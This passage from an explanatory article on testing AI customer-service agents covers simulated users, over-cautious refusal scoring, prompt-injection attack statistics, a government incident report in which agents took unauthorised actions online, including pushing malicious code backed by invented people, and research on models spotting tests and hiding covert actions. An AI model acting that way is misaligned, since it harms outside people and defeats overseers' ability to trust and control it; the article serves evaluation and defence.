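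When users sent incomplete messages, agents failed in different ways on different benchmarks. On MultiWOZ, where agents have to look up how each tool works, they often made up tool settings that didn't exist. They almost never did this on τ-bench, where the documentation is in their standing instructions. A firm that saw this failure in its own tests might fix it by moving the documentation there, without needing a better model.

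Some of the added failures depend on the test's limit of 30 steps per conversation. Shim and colleagues found that 30 steps were generally enough, but GPT-4.1-nano often reached the limit while dealing with complaints. A firm with no such limit might see longer conversations instead of more failures.

Two kinds of uncooperative behaviour together can lower an agent's score more than their separate results suggest. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini's score fell by 3.4 points when the customer talked off topic, by 4.5 when the customer sent incomplete messages, and by 16.6 when the customer did both. A designer who tested each behaviour separately would miss most of the combined drop.

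### Training only on cooperative users

Firms often train a small model on their own dialogues because it is cheaper to run than a large one. Shim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3b on successful MultiWOZ conversations between GPT-4.1-mini and a cooperative simulator. Before training, small models like this one mostly passed less than 4% of cases. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-3b passed 91.6% with cooperative users but only 61.2% when users asked for unavailable services.

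The researchers then trained another copy of the model on dialogues that included all four kinds of resistance. Its pass rate was 93.5% with cooperative users and 85.7% when users asked for unavailable services. The two copies are only 1.9 points apart on a test with only cooperative users, but 24.5 points apart when users ask for unavailable services.

Uncooperative users can also change how agents rank. With cooperative users, the copy of the small model trained only on cooperative dialogues scores almost 14 points higher than the much larger Qwen3-235b. When users ask for unavailable services, the two score about the same, at 61.2% and 62.4%. This comparison is approximate because it combines two of the paper's experiments, but it suggests that the stable order in the table may not hold for agents trained on only one kind of customer.

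The resistant users in the test behaved in the same four ways as those in the training data, so the model may have learned only how one simulator behaves. The mixed training may therefore help less with real customers, who can be difficult in other ways.

### Simulated customers and real people

None of these results show whether simulated customers behave like real ones. In about 70% of comparisons, nine people judged Shim and colleagues' simulator more realistic than one simply instructed to be difficult. This is weak evidence of realism because the comparison was only with another simulator.

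Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with real people more directly. They had 451 people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, three per task, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, passed 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

Picking the highest of 31 results exaggerates the gap, but most of the general-purpose models produced higher pass rates than people did. Four models trained specially to imitate users or human-like behaviour produced lower rates than people. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following the instructions, so they don't take the low rates as a sign of realism. One of the four sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

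The general-purpose simulators make the agent's job easier by being clear. About 29% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15%. In one task, the person playing a customer returning an air purifier typed only a name and postcode, struggled with the identity check and wasn't sure which order it was, so the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, explained everything in full sentences and finished in three turns.

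People's ratings of the conversations also differed from the database check's results. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check successful, and 33% of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues think the check is too strict, because it accepts only one final state of the database. But the players couldn't see the database, so in some of the failed conversations the agent may have told them it had done something when it hadn't.

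### Which tasks simulators misjudge

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) looked at whether the error depends on task difficulty. They ran the τ-bench retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks the agent never passed, three it passed once, and so on up to five times. People in four countries then played the customer in these 18 tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

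The agent passed 45.2% of the time with American participants, compared with 50.0% in the simulated runs. One of the simulator's two largest errors was to overstate success on moderately difficult tasks, where the agent passed 60% of the time in simulation but only 39.0% with people. The other was to understate success on the hardest tasks, which the agent never passed in simulation but passed 30.8% of the time with people.

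These findings are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues. A simulator that understates success on a few very hard tasks can still make a benchmark's average too high if it overstates success on enough of the others. GPT-4o passed 67.8% of the time when it played both the agent and the user on all 115 retail tasks, so most of those tasks aren't very hard for it. But the two studies used different agents, so their figures shouldn't be combined.

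The result for the hardest tasks may be partly due to chance, although this is an inference that the paper doesn't test. The researchers used the same five runs to choose the tasks and to set their simulated pass rates, so their selection, like a filter based on a model's failures, can include tasks that the agent failed by bad luck. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, and one that passes it 30% of the time has a 17% chance. The agent would probably have passed some of the 0% tasks occasionally in further runs with the same simulator.

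Chance can't explain the error on the moderate tasks in the same way. Tasks picked for a rate of 60% from a set averaging 67.8% should, if anything, do slightly better on a rerun, but people got 39.0%. This result's main weakness is that it rests on only three tasks.

The difficulty levels are unstable. When the researchers reran the 18 tasks later in the same study with a less polite simulator, 11 moved to a different level. The researchers conclude that the levels are sensitive to the simulator's prompt. But even with an identical prompt, a task with a 50% chance of passing each run would change level about three-quarters of the time between two sets of five runs.

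People may also have done better on the hardest tasks because the simulator sometimes misunderstood its own instructions, which makes the task fail however good the agent is. Nakash and colleagues had a language model review messages from more than 700 airline conversations, and it judged that the standard simulator had missed the point of its task in 28% of the cases it checked. Their simulator was not GPT-4o, but if GPT-4o makes similar mistakes, some tasks may look hard only because of the simulated customer.

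The choice of simulator alone can also change the score. Seshadri and colleagues ran GPT-4o as the agent on all the retail tasks, and its pass rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could gain about nine points by switching simulators without changing the agent, so anyone publishing a score should name the simulator.

### Dialect

Real customers also differ from one another, and averaging over them hides those differences. Seshadri and colleagues recruited white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English and black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent passed 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

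The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The agent often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item. This happened in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English.

The simulator was also a worse stand-in for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Averaged over the difficulty levels, its pass rates were off by 20.3 points for them and 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English. Since the two groups differed in race as well as dialect, the study can't show that dialect alone caused the gap. Whatever the cause, a firm with customers in both groups can't represent them with one simulated customer.

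Differences between countries were smaller, and none were statistically significant. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent passed 46.2% of the time with Indians, 43.7% with Nigerians and 43.5% with Kenyans, compared with 49.2% with American speakers of the standard dialect.

### The limits of role-play

The people in both studies were also acting. They worked from written instructions about an order that wasn't theirs, with no money of their own at stake. A customer who wants a refund for her own air purifier remembers buying it and cares what happens, so she may explain herself better than a paid participant and also get angrier.

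Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and found the customer at fault in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones. They attribute this to the ambiguity and misunderstanding that people naturally bring. Some of it could also come from participants misreading their instructions, which real customers don't have. If so, the human pass rates underestimate how well the agent would do with real customers.

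Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding conversations that a language model rated as badly role-played by the participant. But the filter may also have removed people who were confusing in the way real customers are, which would raise the human pass rate. The 63.6% is better evidence than any simulator's figure, but still an estimate from one role-playing exercise with one agent.

### Telling the simulator to act human

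An obvious remedy is to tell the simulator how people behave. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, using a prompt based on their own findings. They instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after mistakes.

The new prompt made the simulator less realistic overall. Its score on a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. GPT-5-mini did become less polite and held back more information at the start. But it also showed less emotion, and the share of its messages that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. The average gap between pass rates with simulated users and with human users, across groups of tasks of similar difficulty, grew from 18 to 29 points.

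Seshadri and colleagues had mixed results with smaller changes. Telling GPT-4o to be less polite brought its pass rates closer to those of African American Vernacular English speakers but further from those of Standard American English speakers. Giving it an Indian name and city made it match Indian participants better, but giving it a Kenyan name and city made it match Kenyan participants worse. Each change also involved new runs and new difficulty levels, so some of these shifts may be noise.

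Shim and colleagues found another problem with relying on prompts, which is that they may make a simulated user only slightly more difficult. A simulator told to go off topic and send incomplete messages lowered GPT-4.1-mini's pass rate on MultiWOZ from 93.5% to 87.6%. Their own simulator, which uses separate software to produce the awkward behaviour, lowered it from 92.7% to 76.1%.

A simulator meant to find failures doesn't have to behave like a typical person. Nakash and colleagues save the conversation at an important moment, then resume it with a different reply from the customer, whose goal stays the same. Six full conversations per task revealed failures in 40 of the 50 airline tasks. Two full conversations and four resumed ones per task revealed failures in 43, with slightly less computation. The share of these conversations that fail can't be used to estimate how often the agent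 fails in ordinary use, because the method picks the moments and replies most likely to change what the agent does.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and having people play the customer in a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases. If simulated and human customers lead to the same ranking and conclusions on those tasks, the designer has some reason to trust the rest of the simulated results. This seems the best available compromise, since nobody has yet shown that prompting a simulator can make the check with people unnecessary.

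### When the right answer is no

Some customers ask for things that the agent can do but shouldn't. In one of τ-bench's airline tasks, a passenger wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids. The agent has to refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking instead. In other tasks, the agent should change nothing. These cases matter because an agent that gives in to every request can cost a firm a lot of money.

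They are also easy to grade badly, because an agent that does nothing will pass any task whose right outcome is an unchanged database. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that only returns empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the roughly 35% that Yao and colleagues had reported for an agent built on GPT-4o.

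The same do-nothing agent passed only about 6% of the retail tasks, which include far fewer such cases.

The share of these cases sets a floor under the score, meaning the score that an agent gets for doing nothing. Suppose a timid agent always refuses correctly but passes only 20% of the cases that require action, while a bolder one passes half of each kind. Weighting each agent's two pass rates by the shares of the two kinds gives these scores:

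| Share of do-nothing cases | Do-nothing agent | Timid agent | Bold agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | 24.8% | 50% |
| 38% | 38% | 50.4% | 50% |

With 38% of such cases, the two working agents appear equally good, although one of them can do very little for a customer.

Real agents can score lower than an agent that does nothing, which Zhu and colleagues found passes 38% of the 50 airline tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 models on these tasks, all with the same general-purpose scaffold. At least seven of them scored below 38%. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, GPT-5 30% and GPT-4.1 16%.

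If both studies used the same tasks, GPT-4.1 passed eight of the 50 and failed at least 11 of the 19 that an empty response passes, most likely because it changed something it should have left alone. The best score was Claude Opus 4.1's 27 passes, which could include all 19 of those tasks and eight of the other 31, or none of the 19 and 27 of the 31. Its pass rate on tasks that require action could therefore be anywhere from 26% to 87%.

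This may also help explain why TAU-bench Airline was among the benchmarks in Ndzomga's study where passing one task least predicted passing another. Caution helps on some of its tasks and hurts on the rest, so an agent's results on the two kinds may be only weakly related.

Removing refusal cases would leave the benchmark unable to detect an agent that gives in to everyone. A better solution is to pass the agent only if it looks up the booking and tells the customer why it can't make the change. The designer can also write cases in pairs, such as the same request for a refundable and a non-refundable ticket, and count a pair only if the agent gets both right, so that an agent that always refuses or always complies scores zero.

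Difficult customers also affect what refusal cases measure. Shim and colleagues left out eight τ-bench tasks in which the right answer was to transfer the customer to a human, because agents facing difficult customers used the transfer far too often. An agent that gave up under pressure would have passed those tasks. *Think Before You Act* (2026) reports that agents fail Sierra's newer telecom tasks mainly by giving up too early. A habit of declining that raises an agent's airline score could therefore lower its telecom score.

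### Newer versions of τ-bench

The telecom tasks come from *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), in which the customer also has tools. The agent can't fix the customer's phone itself, so it has to talk the customer through the steps. Agents did much worse at this than when they controlled everything themselves. The simulated customer's behaviour depends on what its tools show about the phone, which gives it fewer chances to make things up.

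In March 2026, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added spoken conversations and banking tasks, and corrected older tasks. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best text agents, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, score about 85% on the tasks that the spoken version reuses. In the spoken version, where the simulated customer can interrupt, the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026.

The banking tasks are harder mainly because of the reading they require. Sierra says a typical task needs information from about 19 of the 698 documents. GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% of the tasks in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% in May, according to ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026). A benchmark can therefore become much harder without making customers less cooperative, and these low scores are little evidence of how agents would handle uncooperative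 customers.

Scores from different releases aren't comparable. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) reports that the March 2026 release edited some retail and airline tasks but kept their old ID numbers, and added a language model's judgement to the grading of 40 retail tasks. The airline tasks kept their original checks, so an agent that does nothing may still pass many of them. Anyone who uses the new release can run such an agent to measure how many tasks it passes, which costs almost nothing.

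## Adding attackers

Unlike a vague or impatient customer, who still wants the agent to succeed, an attacker wants it to misbehave. The attacker can study the agent before choosing an attack, and can try another if the first fails. An adversarial case therefore has no fixed difficulty, and a pass rate on such cases means little unless the designer also states who attacked, what the attacker knew about the agent and how many tries were allowed.

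Most published figures for agents concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The attack succeeds if the agent follows those instructions as if they came from its user.

### Repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

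$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of working at least once in ten tries and a 63% chance in 100. An attacker who keeps trying will probably succeed, even though the developer can truthfully say that the agent resists 99% of attacks.

Real tries are not independent, so the formula is only a starting point. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attacks on the model by the security company Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten tries and 63% with 100. If the tries had been independent, it would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

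One reason for the shortfall is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose attacks work 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 tries at each scenario will break only the weak one, or 10% of scenarios instead of the 63% the formula gives. As long as the attacker doesn't learn from failed attempts, such unevenness can only make the true figure lower than the formula's.

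Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports attacks whose success varied widely between scenarios. In one test the agent operated a computer through its screen, and an automated attacker made 200 tries in each of 14 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 0.54% of its 2,800 tries, and all of the roughly 15 successes were in the same scenario. The formula predicts about nine broken scenarios. In a coding test with 40 scenarios, 0.56% of tries succeeded and 13 scenarios broke, where the formula predicts 27. A firm whose work resembles the weak scenarios faces far more risk than the average suggests, and other firms face less.

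Attackers also repeat themselves. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies. The worst of these hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection contained more copies of them. The test was small and used tasks that simple attacks had already broken, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

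Learning can push the figure the other way, because an attacker who adjusts after each failure may do better on his hundredth try than on his first. But the firm may block him long before then. He also may not need to retry against the same agent, since, as Anthropic points out, a single malicious web page can compromise any agent that reads it. A test should therefore allow as many tries as an attacker would get in practice. That means about five for a customer whom the firm locks out after five suspicious messages, and one per visiting agent for a malicious page on a popular site.

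### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

The easiest way to test resistance is to replay a fixed set of known attacks. Every agent then faces the same attacks, and anyone with the set can repeat the test. But fixed sets go out of date quickly. Anthropic retired one because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and describes a model OpenAI trained to carry out attacks instead.

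Anthropic's replacement is a newer fixed set of 1,130 attacks from a public Gray Swan competition. The attacks cover 28 scenarios, and each worked well against several models. An attacker given 15 tries had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against the weakest GPT-5.6 variant. Choosing attacks by their past success has the same drawback as keeping cases that models fail. For instance, the competitors had attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Anthropic warns that Gemini's score isn't directly comparable with the others.

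In an adaptive test, the attacker refines the attack based on how models respond. Anthropic also reports three such tests: the coding and computer-use tests described above, and one in a web browser. The table shows the results for four Anthropic models with extended reasoning and without extra safeguards.

| Model | Fixed set, chance of success within 15 tries | Coding, scenarios broken in 200 tries each | Computer use, scenarios broken in 200 tries each | Browser, scenarios broken in 10 tries each |
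|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 7 of 14 | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 129 |

Sonnet 5 has the worst score on the fixed attacks but the best in coding and in the browser. Mythos 5 looks almost as safe as Opus 5 on the fixed set, but professional attackers broke it in more than half of the browser scenarios. The tests also differ in setting, scaffold and number of tries, so we can't tell from the table how much of the change in results comes from attackers adapting. Still, the results show that a good score on known attacks is poor evidence of how a model will do elsewhere.

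The setting alone can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reports that injections against Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 tries in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single try succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers given 200 tries succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

Numbers from fixed and adaptive tests can look comparable when they aren't. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963. VentureBeat explains that this was measured on known attacks in one setting. The score implies a failure rate of 3.7%, the same as the share of tries that succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser test. But on the competition attacks, which both models faced, GPT-5.5 failed about ten times as often within 15 tries (20.8% versus 2.0%).

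Adaptive tests have their own weaknesses. Anthropic's coding attacker learned on earlier models before Anthropic used it on the newest ones in the same scenarios. If Opus 4.8 was among those earlier models, some of Opus 5's improvement may come from the attacker having practised on Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says the adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, which can practise on the test scenarios. Real attackers usually can't see the system they are targeting, and each attempt makes them easier to catch.

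Safeguards around the model change the results too. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 scenarios. By the $3/n$ rule, an attacker could still succeed within ten tries in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. A firm should test the agent with the safeguards it will actually use, and test it without them only to learn how much the results depend on them.

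Large public competitions bring in a wider range of attackers. For its challenge of November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8% of the messages succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes. The 2.8% rate therefore combines the results of many people who never succeeded with those of a smaller group who succeeded repeatedly, and a firm has more reason to worry about the second group.

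A model's standing also depends on how many tries the publisher counts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time against the same Nemotron model and 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon. Nemotron's 11.4% in the competition doesn't conflict with the 94.3%, because it is a rate per message across a different set of attacks.

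### Why attacks need ordinary cases beside them

An agent that does nothing resists every attack, so it would come first on a test set made up only of attacks. The set also needs ordinary cases to show how much worse an agent does on ordinary tasks because it resists attacks.

Help Net Security describes a filter called PromptGuard that throws out any document it judges suspicious. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more injections than the researchers' own method, but the agent finished only 16% of its users' tasks because the filter had also thrown out data the agent needed. With the researchers' method, the agent completed 65.0% of tasks that contained no attack, up from 61.9% before. The designer should therefore measure how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, as well as how many attacks it resists.

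Choosing how many of each kind to include is harder. Suppose agent C completes 99% of ordinary requests and resists 80% of attacks, while agent D completes 90% of ordinary requests and resists 98% of attacks. If half the cases are attacks, D leads by 94.0% to 89.5%. If one request in a thousand is an attack, as might happen in a real workload, C leads by 99.0% to 90.0%.

The realistic mix still doesn't determine which agent the firm should use, because the score counts a successful attack as no worse than a failed request. In a thousand requests that include one attack, C fails about 10 ordinary requests and D fails about 100, or 90 more. The attack succeeds against C with probability 0.20 and against D with probability 0.02, so D prevents 0.18 successful attacks on average. D is therefore the better choice if a successful attack harms the firm more than about 500 failed ordinary requests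 (90 / 0.18).

If a failed request costs $8 in staff time, the break-even point is $4,000. Talking the agent into an undeserved $60 refund does far less damage than that, while getting it to hand over other customers' card details does far more. The designer therefore needs to estimate the harm attacks do, as well as their frequency, to weight them, and should separate them by what the attacker stands to gain.

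For these two agents, the break-even cost is always half the number of ordinary requests per attack. Attacks can become more frequent if word spreads that C is easy to fool. If they rise to one request in a hundred, the break-even cost falls to about 50 failed requests. Retries also lower the break-even cost. An attacker who gets ten independent tries succeeds against C 89% of the time and against D 18% of the time. If one customer in a thousand is such an attacker and the rest make one ordinary request each, D is better once a successful attack costs more than about 127 failed requests.

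Two real models show a similar trade-off. Anthropic gave its coding agent 61 malicious requests, such as help with malware, and 61 permitted but sensitive ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses, and ran each one ten times. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious requests and helped with 91.6% of the permitted ones. Claude Opus 5 refused 89.0% and helped with 99.8%. Opus 5 averages higher on an even mix, and Sonnet 5 would average higher only if more than about 71% of the requests were malicious. These permitted requests are the kind a cautious model is most likely to refuse wrongly, so the gap in helpfulness on a firm's everyday coding work is probably much smaller than eight points.

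### What a stress-test rate means

A stress test puts an agent under conditions that make bad behaviour more likely, sometimes without any attacker. The resulting rate measures how often the behaviour occurs under those conditions, not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an example in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on simulated computer networks. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people or organisations on the internet, spread across ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

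Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, but that figure depends on choices AISI made for the test. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It did not explicitly tell the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task's limits, but agents misbehaved even in some runs with correct instructions.

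The rate also depends on the choice of models. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44 runs. Had AISI left Mythos 5 out, the overall rate would have been 1.3%.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and an agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The usual margin of error for ten events in 122 would therefore be misleading, even for these exact conditions.

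AISI says it can't tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. Readers can't estimate this by scaling the 8.2% figure either, because the public versions of these models run with filters on, and nobody has measured how the same agents behave on the same task with filters. The test shows that the behaviour is possible, which is enough reason for AISI to restrict internet access and watch its tests as they run.

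Anthropic monitored its own staff's ordinary use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, about the same rate as for Mythos 5. This is much closer to a rate in ordinary use, at least for work inside Anthropic. It isn't directly comparable with AISI's 21%, because it covers milder behaviour and is a share of responses, and one run of a hacking challenge contains a great many responses.

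### Whether models recognise the test

An extreme test case may also look like a test. An agent that notices may behave better than it would in real use because it expects to be watched, or worse because it thinks its actions won't have consequences. AISI can't yet say when the agents in its incident understood that they were acting on the real internet.

Models are fairly good at spotting tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use, then asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones tested.

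A model that can recognise a test may not think about it unprompted. When AISI examined Opus 5 before release, the model mentioned that it might be being tested in only 9.8% of runs of one safety evaluation and 2.8% of runs of another, which AISI attributes to new methods for making its test environments realistic. But when AISI showed the model real usage alongside an artificial copy and asked which was which, it was right 95% of the time. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it has been fooled. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also supports this conclusion, finding that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to separate test prompts from real ones with moderate accuracy in all six models examined.

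Evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is more mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's stated suspicion of being tested has little effect on what it does. It also cites a study of 25 models, only five of which complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they thought they were being observed. By contrast, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes tests in which models took fewer covert actions (ones they hid from the people in charge) when their written reasoning mentioned a test. Removing that reasoning could make covert actions more common.

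These findings can all be true because they concern different models and different behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. The safest assumption about a particular agent is that recognising a test might affect its behaviour, in a direction the designer doesn't know in advance.

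She can look for warning signs by comparing her cases with real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer of a model called Beam did this with its safety tests. Beam mentioned being tested about as often on most of these tests as on real users' prompts, but more often on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. These adversarial cases looked artificial, so Beam's results on them are the least certain to carry over to real use.

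Building attack cases from real sessions should help, though it won't remove every clue that they are tests. The designer can have the new model rewrite the last reply in a real conversation, as OpenAI does for its estimates of ordinary traffic. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected how test-like a conversation seemed after they replaced its last nine messages. They recommend starting from conversations with models from the same family as the agent being tested. AISI says its safety tests are also easy to recognise because the stakes are higher than in most real work.

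A more direct check is to put the same attack into an invented case and a copy of a real session, then run the agent on both many times. If it resists the attack more often in the invented case, the score from invented cases is probably too high. If the two rates match, the agent's recognition that it is being tested may still be affecting both, because the attack itself could reveal the test.

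## Weighting the cases and reporting the result

A random sample of a firm's requests contains too few awkward or hostile ones to show how an agent handles them, while the average score on a test set full of such requests doesn't reflect performance on the firm's actual workload. A designer can measure both with one test set by sampling the rare, hard cases more heavily and correcting for this when calculating the average.

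### The weighted score

She first finds each stratum's share of the real requests, $W_k$. She then draws $n_k$ cases at random from stratum $k$, and the agent passes a proportion $\hat p_k$ of them. The stratified estimate of the pass rate on the whole workload is the familiar weighted average, with the workload's shares as the weights:

$$\hat p = \sum_k W_k\,\hat p_k$$

Because these weights don't depend on how many cases of each kind she tested, oversampling a stratum doesn't bias the score. It does affect the precision. If the agent attempts each case once, the standard error is

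$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{W_k^2\,p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}}$$

Suppose a firm can run 300 test cases on an agent. The firm's workload is 90% routine, 9% awkward and 1% hostile, and the agent's pass rates on these are 98%, 70% and 30%. Weighting each pass rate by its share of the workload gives 88.2 + 6.3 + 0.3 = 94.8%. If the firm tested 100 cases of each kind and took a plain average, it would get 66.0%, almost 29 points too low for its workload.

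| Way of splitting 300 cases | Routine / awkward / hostile | Standard error, overall | Standard error, hostile cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the workload | 270 / 27 / 3 | 1.1 points | 26 points |
| Equally | 100 / 100 / 100 | 1.3 points | 4.6 points |
| For the smallest overall error | 220 / 72 / 8 | 1.0 points | 16 points |
| With at least 50 hostile cases | 190 / 60 / 50 | 1.1 points | 6.5 points |

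The proportional split gives almost no information about attacks, because its three hostile cases allow only four possible scores. The equal split reduces the error on hostile cases from 26 points to 4.6 and adds only 0.2 points to the overall error. Its overall precision is about the same as that of 300 requests drawn at random without strata.

The equal split is also better for ranking. If every case has a discrimination of 1, the equal split provides about 44 units of information on the agent's ability, compared with about 12 for the proportional split. But this calculation treats handling customers and resisting attackers as one ability, so it is safer to also rank agents separately in each stratum.

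### Dividing the budget

The third row of the table uses a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934:

$$n_k \propto W_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$$

A stratum gets more cases if it makes up more of the workload or if its results are less predictable. *TS-Neyman* (2026) applies this rule to testing machine-learning models and points out that it is hard to use in practice because the designer needs the pass rates before she has measured them.

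One solution is to run a small pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a method for deciding which model outputs people should check. It starts with ten cases from every stratum and adds half a pass and half a failure to each stratum's results, so that ten passes out of ten don't make a stratum look perfectly predictable. It then uses Neyman's rule to allocate the remaining budget. If the pilot for the 300-case test gave 10 routine passes, 7 awkward and 3 hostile, the final split would be about 226 routine cases, 58 awkward and 15 hostile.

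Neyman's rule minimises only the overall error, so it still leaves very few hostile cases. A designer who also wants a precise estimate for a small stratum should set a minimum number of cases for it, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does in its version of the rule. In the table, a minimum of 50 hostile cases gives the same overall error as the proportional split, to one decimal place, and cuts the error on attacks to a quarter.

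The savings in estimating the overall score are usually modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compared several ways of dividing a testing budget between strata. Equal and proportional splits cut the mean squared error to about 91% of that of plain random sampling. A split based on Neyman's rule cut it to about 84%, which saves about 16% of the budget for the same accuracy. The rule cuts the error further in the 300-case example, to about 60%, because the strata there have very different pass rates.

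The standard error can also mislead when failures are rare. An agent that passes 98% of routine cases has a 13% chance of passing all 100 in the equal split. If it does, the formula gives a standard error of zero for the stratum that makes up 90% of the workload, and the designer should use the $3/n$ bound instead. Under that bound, the failure rate on routine requests could be as high as 3%, which could lower the overall score by 2.7 points.

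### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

These standard errors treat the cases as a sample from a larger class of requests. It is often unclear whether published margins of error do the same. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) address this in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

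Suppose an agent always passes 50 of 100 cases and always fails the other 50. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, and another run would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy still has a standard error of five points, because another 100 cases might have included more of the kind it fails. Suppose a second agent has a 50% chance of passing every case. Running each case ten times reduces the standard error of both measures from five points to 1.6, because the only uncertainty came from the agent's inconsistency.

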